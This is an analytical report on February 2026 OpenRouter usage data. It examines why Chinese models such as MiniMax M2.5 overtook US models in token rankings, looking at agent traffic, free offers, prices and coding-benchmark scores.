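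Arcee's Trinity Large accounts for 444 billion tokens, more than the entire US gain between February 7 and 22. Without it, the US total falls from 3.28 to 3.10 trillion and then recovers to 3.21 trillion, so the three large companies' counted use did fall slightly. However, the February 7 total covers seven models and the February 22 total only five. The models that dropped out by February 22 (Opus 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) had 1.05 trillion tokens on February 7. If they kept 18% of that between them, the three companies lost nothing. The share they needed to keep is closer to half, but no more than half, if Opus 4.6 already had nearly enough tokens to make the list on February 7.

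None of the February copies has an OpenAI model in the top ten, so they don't show whether use of OpenAI's models rose or fell.

### Models below tenth place

Total US use could still have fallen, because less-used US models could have lost more tokens than the leading ones gained. This depends mostly on which of the two reported platform totals for February 16 to 22 is right. If the total was 13.95 trillion tokens, use of models outside the top ten held steady and total US use very likely grew. If it was 12.1 trillion, use of models outside the top ten fell by about 1.4 trillion tokens in two weeks. US models made up more than half of that group in early January. If their use fell in proportion, total US use fell by around a tenth.

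*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis (Lisk, 2026), gives another figure for the platform's growth. It uses daily token counts from OpenRouter's pages on individual models and covers the 53 models that entered a weekly top thirty at least once. Their weekly total tripled from 3.23 trillion tokens in late August 2025 to 9.89 trillion in the last week of the data, which end on February 22. Lisk estimates that these models account for about 95% of all tokens, which would put the platform's total at only about 10.4 trillion. That is below both press figures and would mean that models outside the top ten had lost about two-thirds of their traffic in two weeks. This is hard to believe, so the 53 models probably accounted for less of the market by then, or the last week in the thesis isn't the same as the one in the press.

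The evidence therefore best supports the conclusion that use of the leading US models, as a group, held steady or rose. How use of Google's older models and the many small models changed is uncertain.

### Did customers switch, or was the traffic new?

Stable totals do not rule out switching. Some developers could have left Claude for M2.5 while others arrived and chose Claude. The ranking combines all developers' use, so these two changes could cancel out.

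In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), the economist Andrey Fradkin used OpenRouter data to show that new models win users quickly and that their use levels off within weeks. Some took most of their traffic from competing models, while others mainly attracted new use. Apps also commonly used several models at once, which economists call multihoming.

Demirer, Fradkin and two colleagues extended this work later in 2025 in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, which looked at six successful launches on OpenRouter. For each launch, they took the five most popular models at the time and plotted each model's daily tokens for 20 days before and after. An older model's tokens should drop on launch day if the new model took its users. If the new model brought in new use, the older models' tokens should continue as before and the total should rise.

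When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nearly as many tokens as the new model gained, and models from other companies were hardly affected. Claude 4 Sonnet then took its traffic from Claude 3.7, though many developers kept using the older model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model that wasn't among the most capable, appeared to increase total use instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed few visible signs of replacing other models.

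xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 is the closest precedent for February. After its release in late August 2025, xAI took a large part of the market from Google and Anthropic, measured in shares. But Demirer and colleagues found no immediate substitution from other models, and it was the only launch that coincided with an unusual jump in the platform's total. Google and Anthropic had lost share to a US competitor without any obvious loss of use.

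M2.5 looks more like Grok Code Fast 1 than like a new Claude. Between the weeks of February 8 to 14 and February 15 to 21, M2.5 and GLM-5 together gained about 2.5 trillion tokens. The clear declines in the top ten were Kimi K2.5, down by about 275 billion, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, down by about 90 billion, which together equal 15% of the gain. MiniMax's older M2.1 had 404 billion tokens on February 7 and was no longer listed on February 22. Even if all of those tokens moved to M2.5 in that one week, about two-thirds of the gain was new or came from models outside the top ten.

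The method that Demirer and colleagues used would work poorly for February. It has no control group, so it works only if nothing else important happens around the launch. They say that a large developer joining the platform would spoil it, as would a forced move from a discontinued model to its successor. In February, five major models came out within about three weeks, two of them on the same day. A drop in Claude Sonnet 4.5 use in mid-February could be due to Opus 4.6, GLM-5, M2.5 or Sonnet 4.6, and daily totals can't separate their effects.

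Lisk used prices to study substitution, with data that run through the first ten days of M2.5. Prices of individual models hardly ever change, so he grouped models by company and tier, for example all of Google's cheaper models, and tracked the average price customers paid for each group. He then estimated cross-elasticities, which measure the percentage by which use of one product rises when the price of another rises by 1%.

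He found an average of 0.126 between two products of the same type (both open-weight or both closed) and 0.008 between products of different types. So if an open-weight product became 10% cheaper, another open-weight product would lose about 1.3% of its use, and a closed one less than 0.1%. By these estimates, M2.5 should have drawn most of its switchers from DeepSeek, Kimi and other open-weight models, including American ones such as Trinity, and very few from Claude or Gemini.

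This fits the fall in Kimi K2.5, but Trinity and DeepSeek V3.2 held steady or grew. Lisk's estimates are also uncertain, because he had to assume how much AI use takes place outside OpenRouter. He set it equal to the use on OpenRouter, and the model breaks down if outside use is twice as large. All but the last few weeks of his data also predate the new Chinese models. If M2.5 was the first open-weight model that many Claude users considered good enough for their work, customers may have switched from closed to open models more readily than before.

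Some evidence suggests that US customers were changing their habits. Quartz (2026) reports that US companies on OpenRouter sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week from February 8 on, up from an average of 11% over the twelve months before the surge. According to Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a short item with a chart of OpenRouter data, these companies first used Chinese models more than US ones in March. In February, US companies therefore still used US models more than Chinese ones, even though Chinese models led the overall ranking.

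These figures are also shares, and they are compatible with stable use of US models. Wallstreetcn's chart implies that Chinese models had about 19% of US companies' tokens in mid-January. If that share rose to 30%, a 16% increase in the companies' total use would have kept their use of non-Chinese models constant. The platform as a whole probably grew by more than that in the first three weeks of February alone.

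Multihoming makes such additions easy, at least for apps. A coding app that offers Claude can add M2.5 to its menu without removing anything. But an app's total combines the choices of many people, so it doesn't show whether any one of them uses two models. Demirer and colleagues had data on individual firms from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, yet most of these firms still concentrated over 90% of their use on one model. They think the firms were mostly experimenting. If OpenRouter's customers behaved the same way, many of those trying M2.5 in February would have kept a different main model, and those who did switch would have moved nearly everything. But OpenRouter's customers are smaller and younger companies than Azure's, and may be quicker to divide their work among models.

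### What data would settle it?

Public data could show whether the token volume of US models fell. OpenRouter's *Daily token totals for top 50 models* describes a dataset that gives each day's tokens for the fifty most-used models, plus one row for all the rest. Adding up the US models for each day of January and February would add Gemini 2.5 Flash, Flash Lite, Opus 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 back to the count, and probably OpenAI's models as well. If the traffic still missing, shown in the last row, was small, even assigning all of it to one country would not change the result.

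Such a count would also measure change more reliably than share, because differences in how companies count tokens do not affect a comparison of Gemini 3 Flash's use in January and February.

Researchers would need records for each customer to distinguish switching from new traffic, and OpenRouter has these records but does not publish them. They could follow the accounts that used US models in January through the end of February. A customer whose Claude tokens fell as its M2.5 tokens rose would count as switching, while one that kept its Claude use and added M2.5 would count as expanding. Accounts that first appeared in February would count as new traffic. Comparing the three groups would also show whether the US companies kept their old customers or replaced them.

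OpenRouter's public app pages are a partial substitute. For each model, OpenRouter lists the twenty apps that use it most, and each app on those lists has a page showing its use of every model. Saved copies from January and late February would show whether, say, a coding app's Claude traffic fell when M2.5 arrived. These pages leave out smaller apps and everyone who doesn't identify their app to OpenRouter.

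## How much of the new traffic came from agents and free offers?

Agents probably produced most of OpenRouter's traffic growth in February. OpenClaw, Kilo Code and Cline, three apps that run agents, account for about three-quarters of the increase among the platform's twenty largest apps. Free offers probably helped M2.5 reach its mid-February peak, but the model would have led the ranking without that peak.

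### Why agents use so many tokens

A model keeps nothing between API calls, so at each step an agent has to resend its instructions, the descriptions of its tools, the files it has read and the results so far.

Suppose a coding agent needs 30 steps to fix a bug. The first prompt has 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and code. The model replies with 400 tokens, asking to see another file. The agent adds that reply and 1,100 tokens from the file to the next prompt. If every step adds 1,500 tokens in this way, the prompts grow as follows:

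| Step | Tokens in the prompt | Total so far, with replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,400 |
| 10 | 23,500 | 171,500 |
| 20 | 38,500 | 493,000 |
| 30 | 53,500 | 964,500 |

The conversation is about 54,000 tokens long, but OpenRouter counts nearly a million because the model receives most of the text many times. For *n* steps, the prompts add up to 10,000*n* + 750*n*(*n* − 1) tokens, so the total grows faster than the number of steps. A 60-step task would use 3.28 million tokens, 3.4 times as many as a 30-step one. Many agents shorten or summarize their history when it gets long, which slows the growth.

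Some evidence suggests that real agents resend this much. In its announcement of M2.5, Kilo, the company behind Kilo Code, put the model's price at $0.30 per million input tokens, or $0.06 on average after discounts for reused text. At least 80% of the input would have to be reused to bring the average down that far, even if reused text were free.

The discounts exist because a host can store its work on text it has already processed, so an agent's computing needs grow less than its token count. Marks reports that an agent needs 5 to 30 times as much computing as a chatbot for a task, but the 30-step task uses roughly 2,000 times as many tokens as a short question with a 400-token answer.

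### How common were agents before February?

In its *State of AI* study, OpenRouter found that programming's share of tokens rose from about 11% in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year. The length of programming prompts, often more than 20,000 tokens, suggests that agents sent many of them, though developers can also paste code into a chat window themselves.

Tool calls are a more direct sign of agent use. A tool call is a model's reply that directs the agent to take an action, such as opening a file or running a test. According to SaaStr, a publisher for software founders, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, said in a talk that the share of requests ending in a tool call rose from under 5% to over 25% in twelve months. TeamDay's *OpenRouter COO*, a summary of a talk by Clark, gives the same figures but reports the fivefold rise for Anthropic's models, so the share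 across the platform may have been different.

Gülen and Yang (2026), in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, both wrote that agents generated more than half of all output tokens. Yang credits this to the *State of AI* study, but the study found that more than half of all tokens went through reasoning models by late 2025. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. They can answer a single question without any agent, so the two shares could be quite different. On agents, the study said only that they would handle the majority of use "soon enough, if not already".

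### OpenClaw, Kilo Code and Cline

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers for coding and for errands such as managing email. Kilo Code and Cline are coding agents that work inside a programmer's editor. All three let users choose among models from many companies.

OpenClaw led the list of top apps in all three February copies of OpenRouter's ranking page, with 140, 291 and 316 billion tokens. The copies don't show what period these totals cover, but a comparison of work and leisure apps suggests that each total is for a single day, probably the last full day before the copy was made. The figures below are in billions of tokens.

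| App | Main use | Friday, February 6 | Saturday, February 21 | Tuesday, February 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Personal agent | 140 | 291 | 316 |
| Kilo Code | Coding | 90.9 | 142 | 180 |
| Cline | Coding | 14 | 52.4 | 55.1 |
| LiteLLM | Connecting software to models | 49 | 33.5 | 61.3 |
| Claude Code | Coding | 20.8 | 18.7 | 25.9 |
| Janitor AI | Character chat | 32 | 28.2 | 28.3 |
| Pax Historia | Game | 4.09 | 9.67 | 5.88 |

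Traffic from LiteLLM and Claude Code, which people use mostly for work, was lower on the Saturday and higher again on the Tuesday. Pax Historia's traffic was higher on the Saturday and lower on the Tuesday, and Janitor AI's hardly changed between the two days. A seven-day total wouldn't show this pattern, because it always includes one Saturday and one Tuesday.

OpenClaw's later total also fits a rate of 300 billion tokens a day better than 300 billion a week. Marks gives the total as 20.4 trillion tokens as of April 2026. Processing that many would have taken 68 weeks at the weekly rate but only 68 days at the daily rate, which is about the time between early February and mid-April.

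If the figures are daily, OpenClaw used tokens on February 21 at a rate of about 2 trillion a week, roughly one-sixth of all OpenRouter traffic under either reported platform total.

Between February 6 and 24, the combined daily use of the twenty largest apps rose from 495 to 904 billion tokens. OpenClaw contributed 43% of the increase, Kilo Code 22% and Cline 10%. By February 21, these three apps were using about 1.7 trillion more tokens a week than on February 6. Over roughly the same time, the whole platform's weekly use grew by between 2.1 and 4 trillion tokens, so the three apps accounted for about 40% to 80% of its growth. This estimate could be far off because it multiplies single-day figures by seven and relies on a forum commenter's platform total for early February.

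The app list doesn't show which models OpenClaw's users chose in February. By March 13, their top three models were all Chinese, according to City News Service's *Shanghai AI Models Surge in Global Popularity* (2026): Step 3.5 Flash, from the Shanghai company StepFun, then Kimi K2.5 and M2.5. If February was similar, OpenClaw's growth alone could explain a good part of the Chinese models' gain.

### What was free in February?

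Kilo announced that M2.5 would be free to all its users for the model's first week. The announcement gives no date, but Gülen puts the start at February 12, the day M2.5 came out. On February 13, Cline made both M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 free "for a limited time" in a new command-line version, according to its post that day, which is included in TestingCatalog's *Cline drops CLI 2.0 coding agent* (2026). M2.5 was also free in Cline's code-editor versions, according to a summary of a Cline post by Flores in *MiniMax M2.5 in Cline*.

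These were two of several offers that covered all three of the new Chinese models:

| Model | Where it was free | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Kilo Code | One week from about January 27, possibly longer |
| Kimi K2.5 | Cline | From February 13, end not announced |
| GLM-5, under the name Pony Alpha | OpenRouter, Kilo Code | From February 6 |
| GLM-5 | Kilo Code | From its launch, end not announced |
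| M2.5 | Kilo Code | One week from February 12 |
| M2.5 | Cline | From February 13, end not announced |
| M2.5 | Qoder | February 12 to 15 |

Qoder, another coding tool, isn't among OpenRouter's twenty largest apps in any of the February copies, so its offer (Qoder, 2026) probably had little effect on the ranking.

Kilo's *We're Making Kimi K2.5 Free For One Week* confirms the length of the first offer but not its dates. AI Hackers' *FREE KIMI K2.5 ACTIVE* (2026) gives the dates as January 27 to February 3 and adds that free access continued afterwards. It is a weak source because it describes the promotion as over, yet its list of offers was verified on February 1, two days before the end date it gives.

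Kimi K2.5's traffic doesn't closely follow the known free offers, although forum user humanspiral called free access through OpenClaw "a big reason" for its lead in early February. Traffic rose from 856 billion tokens in the week to February 7 to about 1.4 trillion the following week, after Kilo's free week was due to end. It then fell to 1.1 trillion in the week after Cline's offer began. The arrival of M2.5, which was also free to Cline's users, is a more likely cause of that fall than any change in Kimi's price.

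### Pony Alpha, the anonymous preview of GLM-5

Z.ai let developers test GLM-5 for free before they knew who had made it. On February 6, OpenRouter released a model called Pony Alpha without naming its maker. Kilo also offered it and told users it couldn't reveal the lab. The maker recorded users' prompts and the model's replies and could use them to improve the model. Developers soon guessed it was a GLM model, partly because its replies sometimes identified it as one. Kilo's *The Secret is Out* confirmed the guess, and OpenRouter's *Pony Alpha* (2026) describes the model as an early testing version of GLM-5.

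According to Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026), Pony Alpha, a preview of GLM-5, processed more than 40 billion tokens on its first day. Those tokens didn't count toward GLM-5 because the preview had its own entry on OpenRouter. The preview may still have given developers a reason to try GLM-5 as soon as it launched under its own name. By February 14, two or three days after its launch, GLM-5 had processed about 370 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion a day.

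American companies have used the same method. Hugging Face lists two earlier anonymous models on OpenRouter, Quasar Alpha (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) and Sherlock Alpha (xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast). The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* reports that Z.ai did it again in August 2026 with Ox Alpha, a free model that reached the top of OpenRouter's charts while still anonymous.

### Did the free traffic count toward M2.5's total?

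A free offer in Kilo Code could raise M2.5's place in the ranking only if the requests went through OpenRouter and OpenRouter counted them under the main M2.5 entry. Neither company has published a breakdown, and the evidence on whether OpenRouter counted them this way is mixed.

The app list shows that Kilo sent a lot of traffic through OpenRouter. Kilo's *MiniMax M2.5 (free)* (2026) gives pricing details from OpenRouter and the identifier "minimax/minimax-m2.5:free", which has the ending that OpenRouter uses for free versions. OpenRouter (2026) has a separate free version of M2.5, with limits on how many requests a user can make. But the ranking lists free versions as separate entries, and M2.5's entry in the February copies has no "(free)" label, so its 2.83 trillion tokens belong to the paid version. Kilo's free users added to that number only if Kilo called the paid version and someone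 other than the user, perhaps Kilo or MiniMax, paid for it.

The timing suggests that at least some of them did count. Kilo's week would have run from February 12 to 18. M2.5's traffic peaked at about 500 billion tokens a day from February 15 to 17, then averaged 330 billion a day from February 18 to 21 and 255 billion from February 22 to 24. These averages fit a sudden drop when the offer ended. If traffic was still at 500 billion on February 18, it averaged about 270 billion a day over the next three days, close to its later level. But the averages also fit a gradual decline, and many new models lose traffic once developers have finished trying them out.

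Cline's daily traffic on OpenRouter nearly quadrupled between February 6 and 21. The new command-line version probably accounts for some of the increase, but free access to two popular models also gave people an obvious reason to use Cline more.

### Would M2.5 have led without the offers?

M2.5's traffic after February 21, 255 billion tokens a day, gives a rough idea of its use without Kilo's promotion. At that rate, M2.5 would have processed 3.3 trillion tokens by February 24 instead of 4.55 trillion. By this estimate, the free week and launch excitement together produced about a quarter of its tokens.

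At the lower rate, about 1.8 trillion tokens a week, M2.5 would still have ranked first. Kimi K2.5 was second around February 22 with 1.1 trillion. Chinese models' share of the top ten would have been 56% instead of 61%.

Some of the later traffic may also have been free. Cline hadn't announced an end date, and Kilo's model page still describes M2.5 as free at some point after the launch, so free access may have lasted beyond the first week or come back. But on February 24, Cline's OpenRouter traffic across all models was 55 billion tokens. Even if all of it was free use of M2.5, the model had about 1.4 trillion tokens a week from elsewhere. Kilo's 180 billion a day could include more free use of M2.5, though its users had more than 500 models to choose from, and GLM-5 was also free there for a time.

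M2.5 was still first at the end of February, about ten days after Kilo's free week. According to Lv, it was third in the week before March 23, behind models from Xiaomi and StepFun. Free access can explain a high peak, but it does not easily explain why M2.5 was still in the top three more than a month after its launch.

Free use can still matter to the rankings. Its role is clearer in later cases because OpenRouter listed the free version under its own name. The Manila Times' *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026) reports that a free version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus led the ranking from March 30 to April 5 with 4.6 trillion tokens. Sinolytics, a consultancy, attributed a later rise of about 150% in weekly tokens to free versions of Hy3, from China's Tencent, and Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the American company Nvidia.

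### Free use of US models

Trinity Large, an American model, was the only one in the late-February top ten with a "(free)" label. It accounted for 13% of the US tokens in the top ten, so a fair correction for free use should apply to both US and Chinese models. If M2.5 had been used at its later rate and Trinity's tokens were excluded, the Chinese share around February 22 would have been 60%, almost the same as the uncorrected figure.

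xAI had also launched Grok Code Fast 1 with a free period, in August 2025. The *State of AI* study left xAI out of its chart of programming use for this reason. In its chart of reasoning models, it excluded only the tokens from the free launch period, and Grok Code Fast 1 still came first. The model was also first on the whole platform in December, more than three months after its release. Its free launch may have helped it find users, but many of them evidently stayed when they had to pay.

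### Chris Clark's remark on US companies

The most widely repeated statement about who was running these agents comes from Clark, whom Gülen quotes as saying that Chinese open-weight models were "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms". Gülen's article of February 25 is the earliest known source for the quotation, and Gülen doesn't mention when or where Clark said it. Yang later quoted Clark in different words but cited Gülen's article, so the second version isn't independent confirmation.

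The remark is still plausible. In the talk that TeamDay summarizes, Clark described companies whose agents use more than one model. A leading model such as Claude or Gemini plans the work and makes the difficult decisions, and a cheaper one, such as Qwen or a MiniMax model, carries out the steps. He said the cheaper models had worse judgment but were very accurate at using tools.

This arrangement would send most of the tokens to the cheaper model. Suppose that in the 30-step task Claude handles the first step and a review at step 15, and M2.5 handles the rest. Claude would process about 42,000 tokens and M2.5 about 923,000. A company that added such an agent would use more of both models, but its M2.5 token count would rise about 22 times as much as its Claude token count.

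## Why did developers choose the Chinese models?

Developers probably chose M2.5 and the other Chinese models because they were cheap and good enough for agent work. At list prices, a long agent task cost about one-seventeenth as much on M2.5 as on Claude Opus 4.6. The two models scored about the same on the best-known coding test, though Opus 4.6 was clearly better on newer problems. Price can't be the whole explanation, because MiniMax had charged the same for M2.1, which developers used far less.

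### What did the models cost?

Companies charge separately for input (the prompt) and output (the completion), and a token of output costs several times as much as a token of input. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls to finish a large coding task, with an average prompt of 50,000 tokens and an average reply of 1,000. It uses 10 million prompt tokens and 0.2 million completion tokens. Without any discount for reused text, the task costs:

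| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $3.24 |
| GLM-5 | $1.00 | $3.20 | $10.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $33.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $55.00 |

The M2.5 price is from MiniMax's price list, *Pay as You Go*, and the GLM-5 price is from a blog post by mlabonne (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* gives the same price for both Sonnet models. In its Opus 4.6 announcement, Anthropic also set a higher price ($10 and $37.50) for prompts above 200,000 tokens, but the prompts in this example are shorter.

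Some sources give other prices for M2.5. MiniMax's model card, the description published with the model, lists the fast version at $0.30 for input and $2.40 for output, and the standard version at half that, or $0.15 for input. MiniMax's price list instead gives input prices of $0.30 for the standard version and $0.60 for the fast one. Customers almost certainly paid $0.30 for standard input, since most other hosts charged the same. The $1.10 output price in some comparisons comes from a single host, Chutes, according to Price Per Token's *MiniMax M2.5 API Pricing 2026* (2026). Using it would lower the cost of the task by two cents.

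A more serious mistake is to give Opus's output price as $75. Anthropic's *Pricing* shows that this was the price of the older Opus 4 and 4.1, whose input price was $15. VentureBeat apparently used the old input price when it compared $15 with $3 in an article on Sonnet 4.6. At the old prices, the task would cost $165, or 51 times as much as on M2.5, instead of the correct 17 times.

### How does reused text change the gap?

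Most of an agent's input is reused text, which many hosts process at a discount. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic charged 10% of the normal input price for reused text and 125% for text it was storing for the first time. MiniMax's prices for M2.5 ($0.03 and $0.375) are in the same proportions.

If 90% of the prompt tokens are reused and the agent pays the storage price for the rest, the task costs:

| Who gets the discount | M2.5 | Opus 4.6 | Ratio |
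|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $3.24 | $55.00 | 17 |
| Both | $0.89 | $15.75 | 18 |
| Opus 4.6 only | $3.24 | $15.75 | 5 |
| M2.5 only | $0.89 | $55.00 | 62 |

So reuse hardly changes the ratio if both models get the discount, although the saving from choosing M2.5 shrinks from about $52 to $15. A 90% rate is realistic, since SWE-rebench (2026), a coding benchmark discussed below, measured 90.4% for M2.5 and 92.9% for Opus 4.6.

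The cases in the other two rows also occurred in practice. Price Per Token listed 13 hosts of M2.5 on February 27, and seven of them showed no discount for reused text. One of the seven was DeepInfra, which had the lowest list price ($0.27 and $0.95). OpenRouter was still sending most traffic to the cheapest host, so some customers may have paid more for an agent task than they would have at a host with a higher list price. However, Kilo's average input price of $0.06 suggests that most of its traffic got the discount.

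With Anthropic's models, developers had to turn caching on. SWE-rebench found that its average cost per problem with Claude Sonnet 4 fell from $5.29 to $0.91 between two monthly rounds in 2025, mostly because it had enabled caching. A developer who had never turned caching on would have seen a much larger saving from switching to M2.5 than one who had.

List prices can be misleading. A later copy of OpenRouter's page for M2.5 lists only two remaining hosts, and the one with the lower list price for input cost customers more on average. It listed $0.27 but reused only 45% of input, so its customers paid $0.16. The other listed $0.30 but reused 75%, so its customers paid $0.12.

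Cost also depends on how many tokens a model needs for a task. On SWE-rebench's problems from February 2026, M2.5 used an average of 2.33 million tokens per problem and Opus 4.6 used 1.30 million. The average cost per problem was $0.13 for M2.5 and $1.12 for Opus 4.6. MiniMax similarly estimated that M2.5 cost 10% as much as Opus 4.6 per task. For coding agents, it is therefore more accurate to describe M2.5 as about nine times cheaper than seventeen times cheaper.

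### Why could M2.5 be so cheap?

Developers chose M2.5 partly because of its design. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that many of its layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts. In each of these layers, a component called a router selects a few experts to process each token, and the others do no work on it. M2.5 uses eight experts per token, according to NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2.5 Overview* (2026).

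M2.5 has 229 billion parameters, according to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026). About 4% of them, or 10 billion, are active for each token, according to mlabonne. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so M2.5 needs about 20 billion operations per token. A model of the same size that used all its parameters would need about 458 billion.

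The design saves computation but not memory. The router may pick any expert for the next token, so the host has to keep all 229 billion parameters loaded. Small hosts with little traffic therefore gain less than large ones, which can spread the cost of the memory over many requests at once.

The design doesn't explain the price gap between M2.5 and Opus 4.6, however. Anthropic hasn't published the size or design of its models, and Opus 4.6 may be a mixture-of-experts model too. A larger model and a larger profit margin could each account for some of the gap.

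Competition among hosts is the second likely reason, though the evidence that it affected the price is limited. Two weeks after M2.5's release, 13 companies were selling access to it. Nine of them charged $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output, the same as MiniMax. Only two charged less, and the cheapest was 10% below MiniMax on input and 21% below on output. MiniMax had set its price before competing hosts had the model, so competition probably did more to keep the price from rising than to bring it down. Some hosts also offered little real competition because their services were often down. Together's was up 79% of the time and Clarifai's 37%.

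Thin margins are a third possibility, but this is little more than guesswork because nobody has published what it costs MiniMax to serve M2.5. A rough calculation can be made from chip costs. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* puts an Nvidia H100 at $1.17 an hour in July 2026. Four of them have enough memory for the model and cost $4.68 an hour. MiniMax says that running M2.5 continuously at 50 tokens per second costs the customer $0.30 an hour. Sixteen such streams would cover the cost of the chips, and a server can normally handle more than that. The calculation leaves out idle time, staff and the difference between February and July prices.

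The other hosts' prices are better evidence. Companies such as DeepInfra and Fireworks had no stake in MiniMax's success, yet they sold M2.5 at the same price or less. Some may have accepted losses to attract customers, but it's unlikely that nearly all of them did. The price therefore probably covered the cost of running the model, though it may not have covered the cost of training it, which only MiniMax had to pay.

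### How good were the models at coding?

SWE-bench Verified was the usual test of coding agents in February 2026. It consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, including 231 from the web framework Django. Each problem is based on a bug report or request that the project's programmers have already dealt with. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and edits the code. Tests then determine whether the problem is solved.

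MiniMax reported 80.2% for M2.5, and Aigazine gives 80.8% for Opus 4.6. Each company tested its own model, and the setups differed. For its figure, MiniMax ran the problems in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with the standard instructions replaced, and averaged four runs. MiniMax also tested both models in two other agents. M2.5 scored 79.7% in Droid and 76.1% in OpenCode, and Opus 4.6 scored 78.9% and 75.9%. The choice of agent changed M2.5's score by four points, far more than the difference between the models.

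The SWE-bench team then ran the current models in the same simple agent with the same instructions. Willison reported the results on February 19. Claude Opus 4.5 was first with 76.8%, Gemini 3 Flash and M2.5 had 75.8%, and Opus 4.6 had 75.6%. On 500 problems, chance can easily move a score by two points, so these four models were effectively tied. MiniMax's claim to match Anthropic's best models on this test was therefore correct.

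SWE-bench Verified was itself a flawed benchmark. Its tasks and their solutions had been public for years, and models may have seen them in training. OpenAI reported signs of this, as well as faulty tests, in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), published on February 23. By September the benchmark was no longer useful for comparing the best models. The leader in Vals AI's archived ranking, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), scored 97%.

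SWE-rebench tries to avoid the problem by taking its tasks from recent changes to open-source projects, so that a model is unlikely to have seen the solutions. According to Nebius' *SWE-rebench*, the benchmark also uses the same agent for all models and tracks which tasks are older than a model. It averages several attempts at each task, since a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

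The SWE-rebench results available to developers in February covered 48 problems from January. AI-Radar (2026) reported 51.7% for Opus 4.6, 42.1% for GLM-5 and 39.6% for M2.5. Kimi K2.5 had 37.9%. Results for 57 problems from February followed in March. By then, SWE-rebench had removed its 80-step limit and begun to give agents more information on some tasks, so the scores for the two months aren't comparable. The next table shows the February results for the eight models that were also in OpenRouter's top ten around February 25, from cheapest to most expensive.

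| Model | SWE-bench Verified, same agent | SWE-rebench | Cost per problem | Tokens per problem | OpenRouter rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5 | 75.8% | 54.6% | $0.13 | 2.33 million | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4% | 58.5% | $0.21 | 1.54 million | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | 52.5% | $0.26 | 1.95 million | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.8% | 60.9% | $0.75 | 3.06 million | 5 |
| GLM-5 | 72.8% | 62.8% | $0.76 | 2.22 million | 4 |
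| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 60.7% | $1.02 | 2.09 million | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 65.3% | $1.12 | 1.30 million | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.8% | 60.0% | $1.18 | 2.41 million | 8 |

Opus 4.6 led M2.5 by 11 points on the February problems and by 12 on the January ones. Each gap is only about six problems, but two separate sets gave the same result, so the lead is probably real.

M2.5 scored 21 points lower on SWE-rebench than on SWE-bench Verified. It may have learned Verified's older problems, or ones very like them, in training, or it may cope less well with unfamiliar projects. Chinese models in general didn't have this weakness. The scores of GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 each dropped by 10 points, the same as Opus 4.6's, while Gemini 3 Flash's dropped by 23.

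For many developers, M2.5 would have been better value even with the lower score. It cost about $0.24 per solved problem, compared with about $1.72 for Opus 4.6 (the cost per problem divided by the share of problems solved). Given five attempts at each SWE-rebench problem, M2.5 solved 63.2% of them at least once, at a cost of about $0.65 per problem. A developer with good automatic tests to pick out the successful attempt could get nearly the result of one attempt by Opus 4.6 (65.3%) for a little over half the price. Without such tests, a programmer has to check the work, and an hour of their time costs far more than the tokens.

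M2.5's strengths were also narrow. In MiniMax's own tests without tools, it scored 19.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, compared with 30.7% for Opus 4.6. M2.5 was also behind on mathematics and scientific programming. It was well ahead on a test of following instructions (70% to 53%), a useful skill for an agent carrying out someone else's plan.

### Does price explain the ranking?

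The table partly supports the idea that price decided the ranking. The three models that cost the least per problem held the top three ranks on OpenRouter, the two mid-priced models were fourth and fifth, and the three Claude models were seventh or lower. Ranking the models by ability would nearly reverse this order. DeepSeek V3.2 would probably have been cheaper in ordinary use, since SWE-rebench's own servers reused only 16% of its tokens. Sonnet 4.6 had been out for only about a week. Neither point changes the general pattern.

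However, eight successful models are a biased sample, because they exclude cheap models that nobody wanted. OpenRouter's *State of AI* study found almost no relationship between price and total use in a much larger group of models. A model with a 10% lower price had only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. By that measure, M2.5, at one-seventeenth of the price of Opus 4.6, should have had 14% to 21% more tokens than Opus 4.6, but it had 4.5 times as many in the week to February 22.

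The study compares different models and doesn't track what happens when one model becomes cheaper, so its result doesn't prove that developers are indifferent to price. Expensive models tend to be better, so the effect of quality can hide the effect of price. Many very cheap models are also too weak for most work. Qwen 2 7B cost $0.05 per million tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.15, yet Gemini had nearly 6,000 times the use. Claude Sonnet 4, which was far more expensive than either, was used even more than Gemini.

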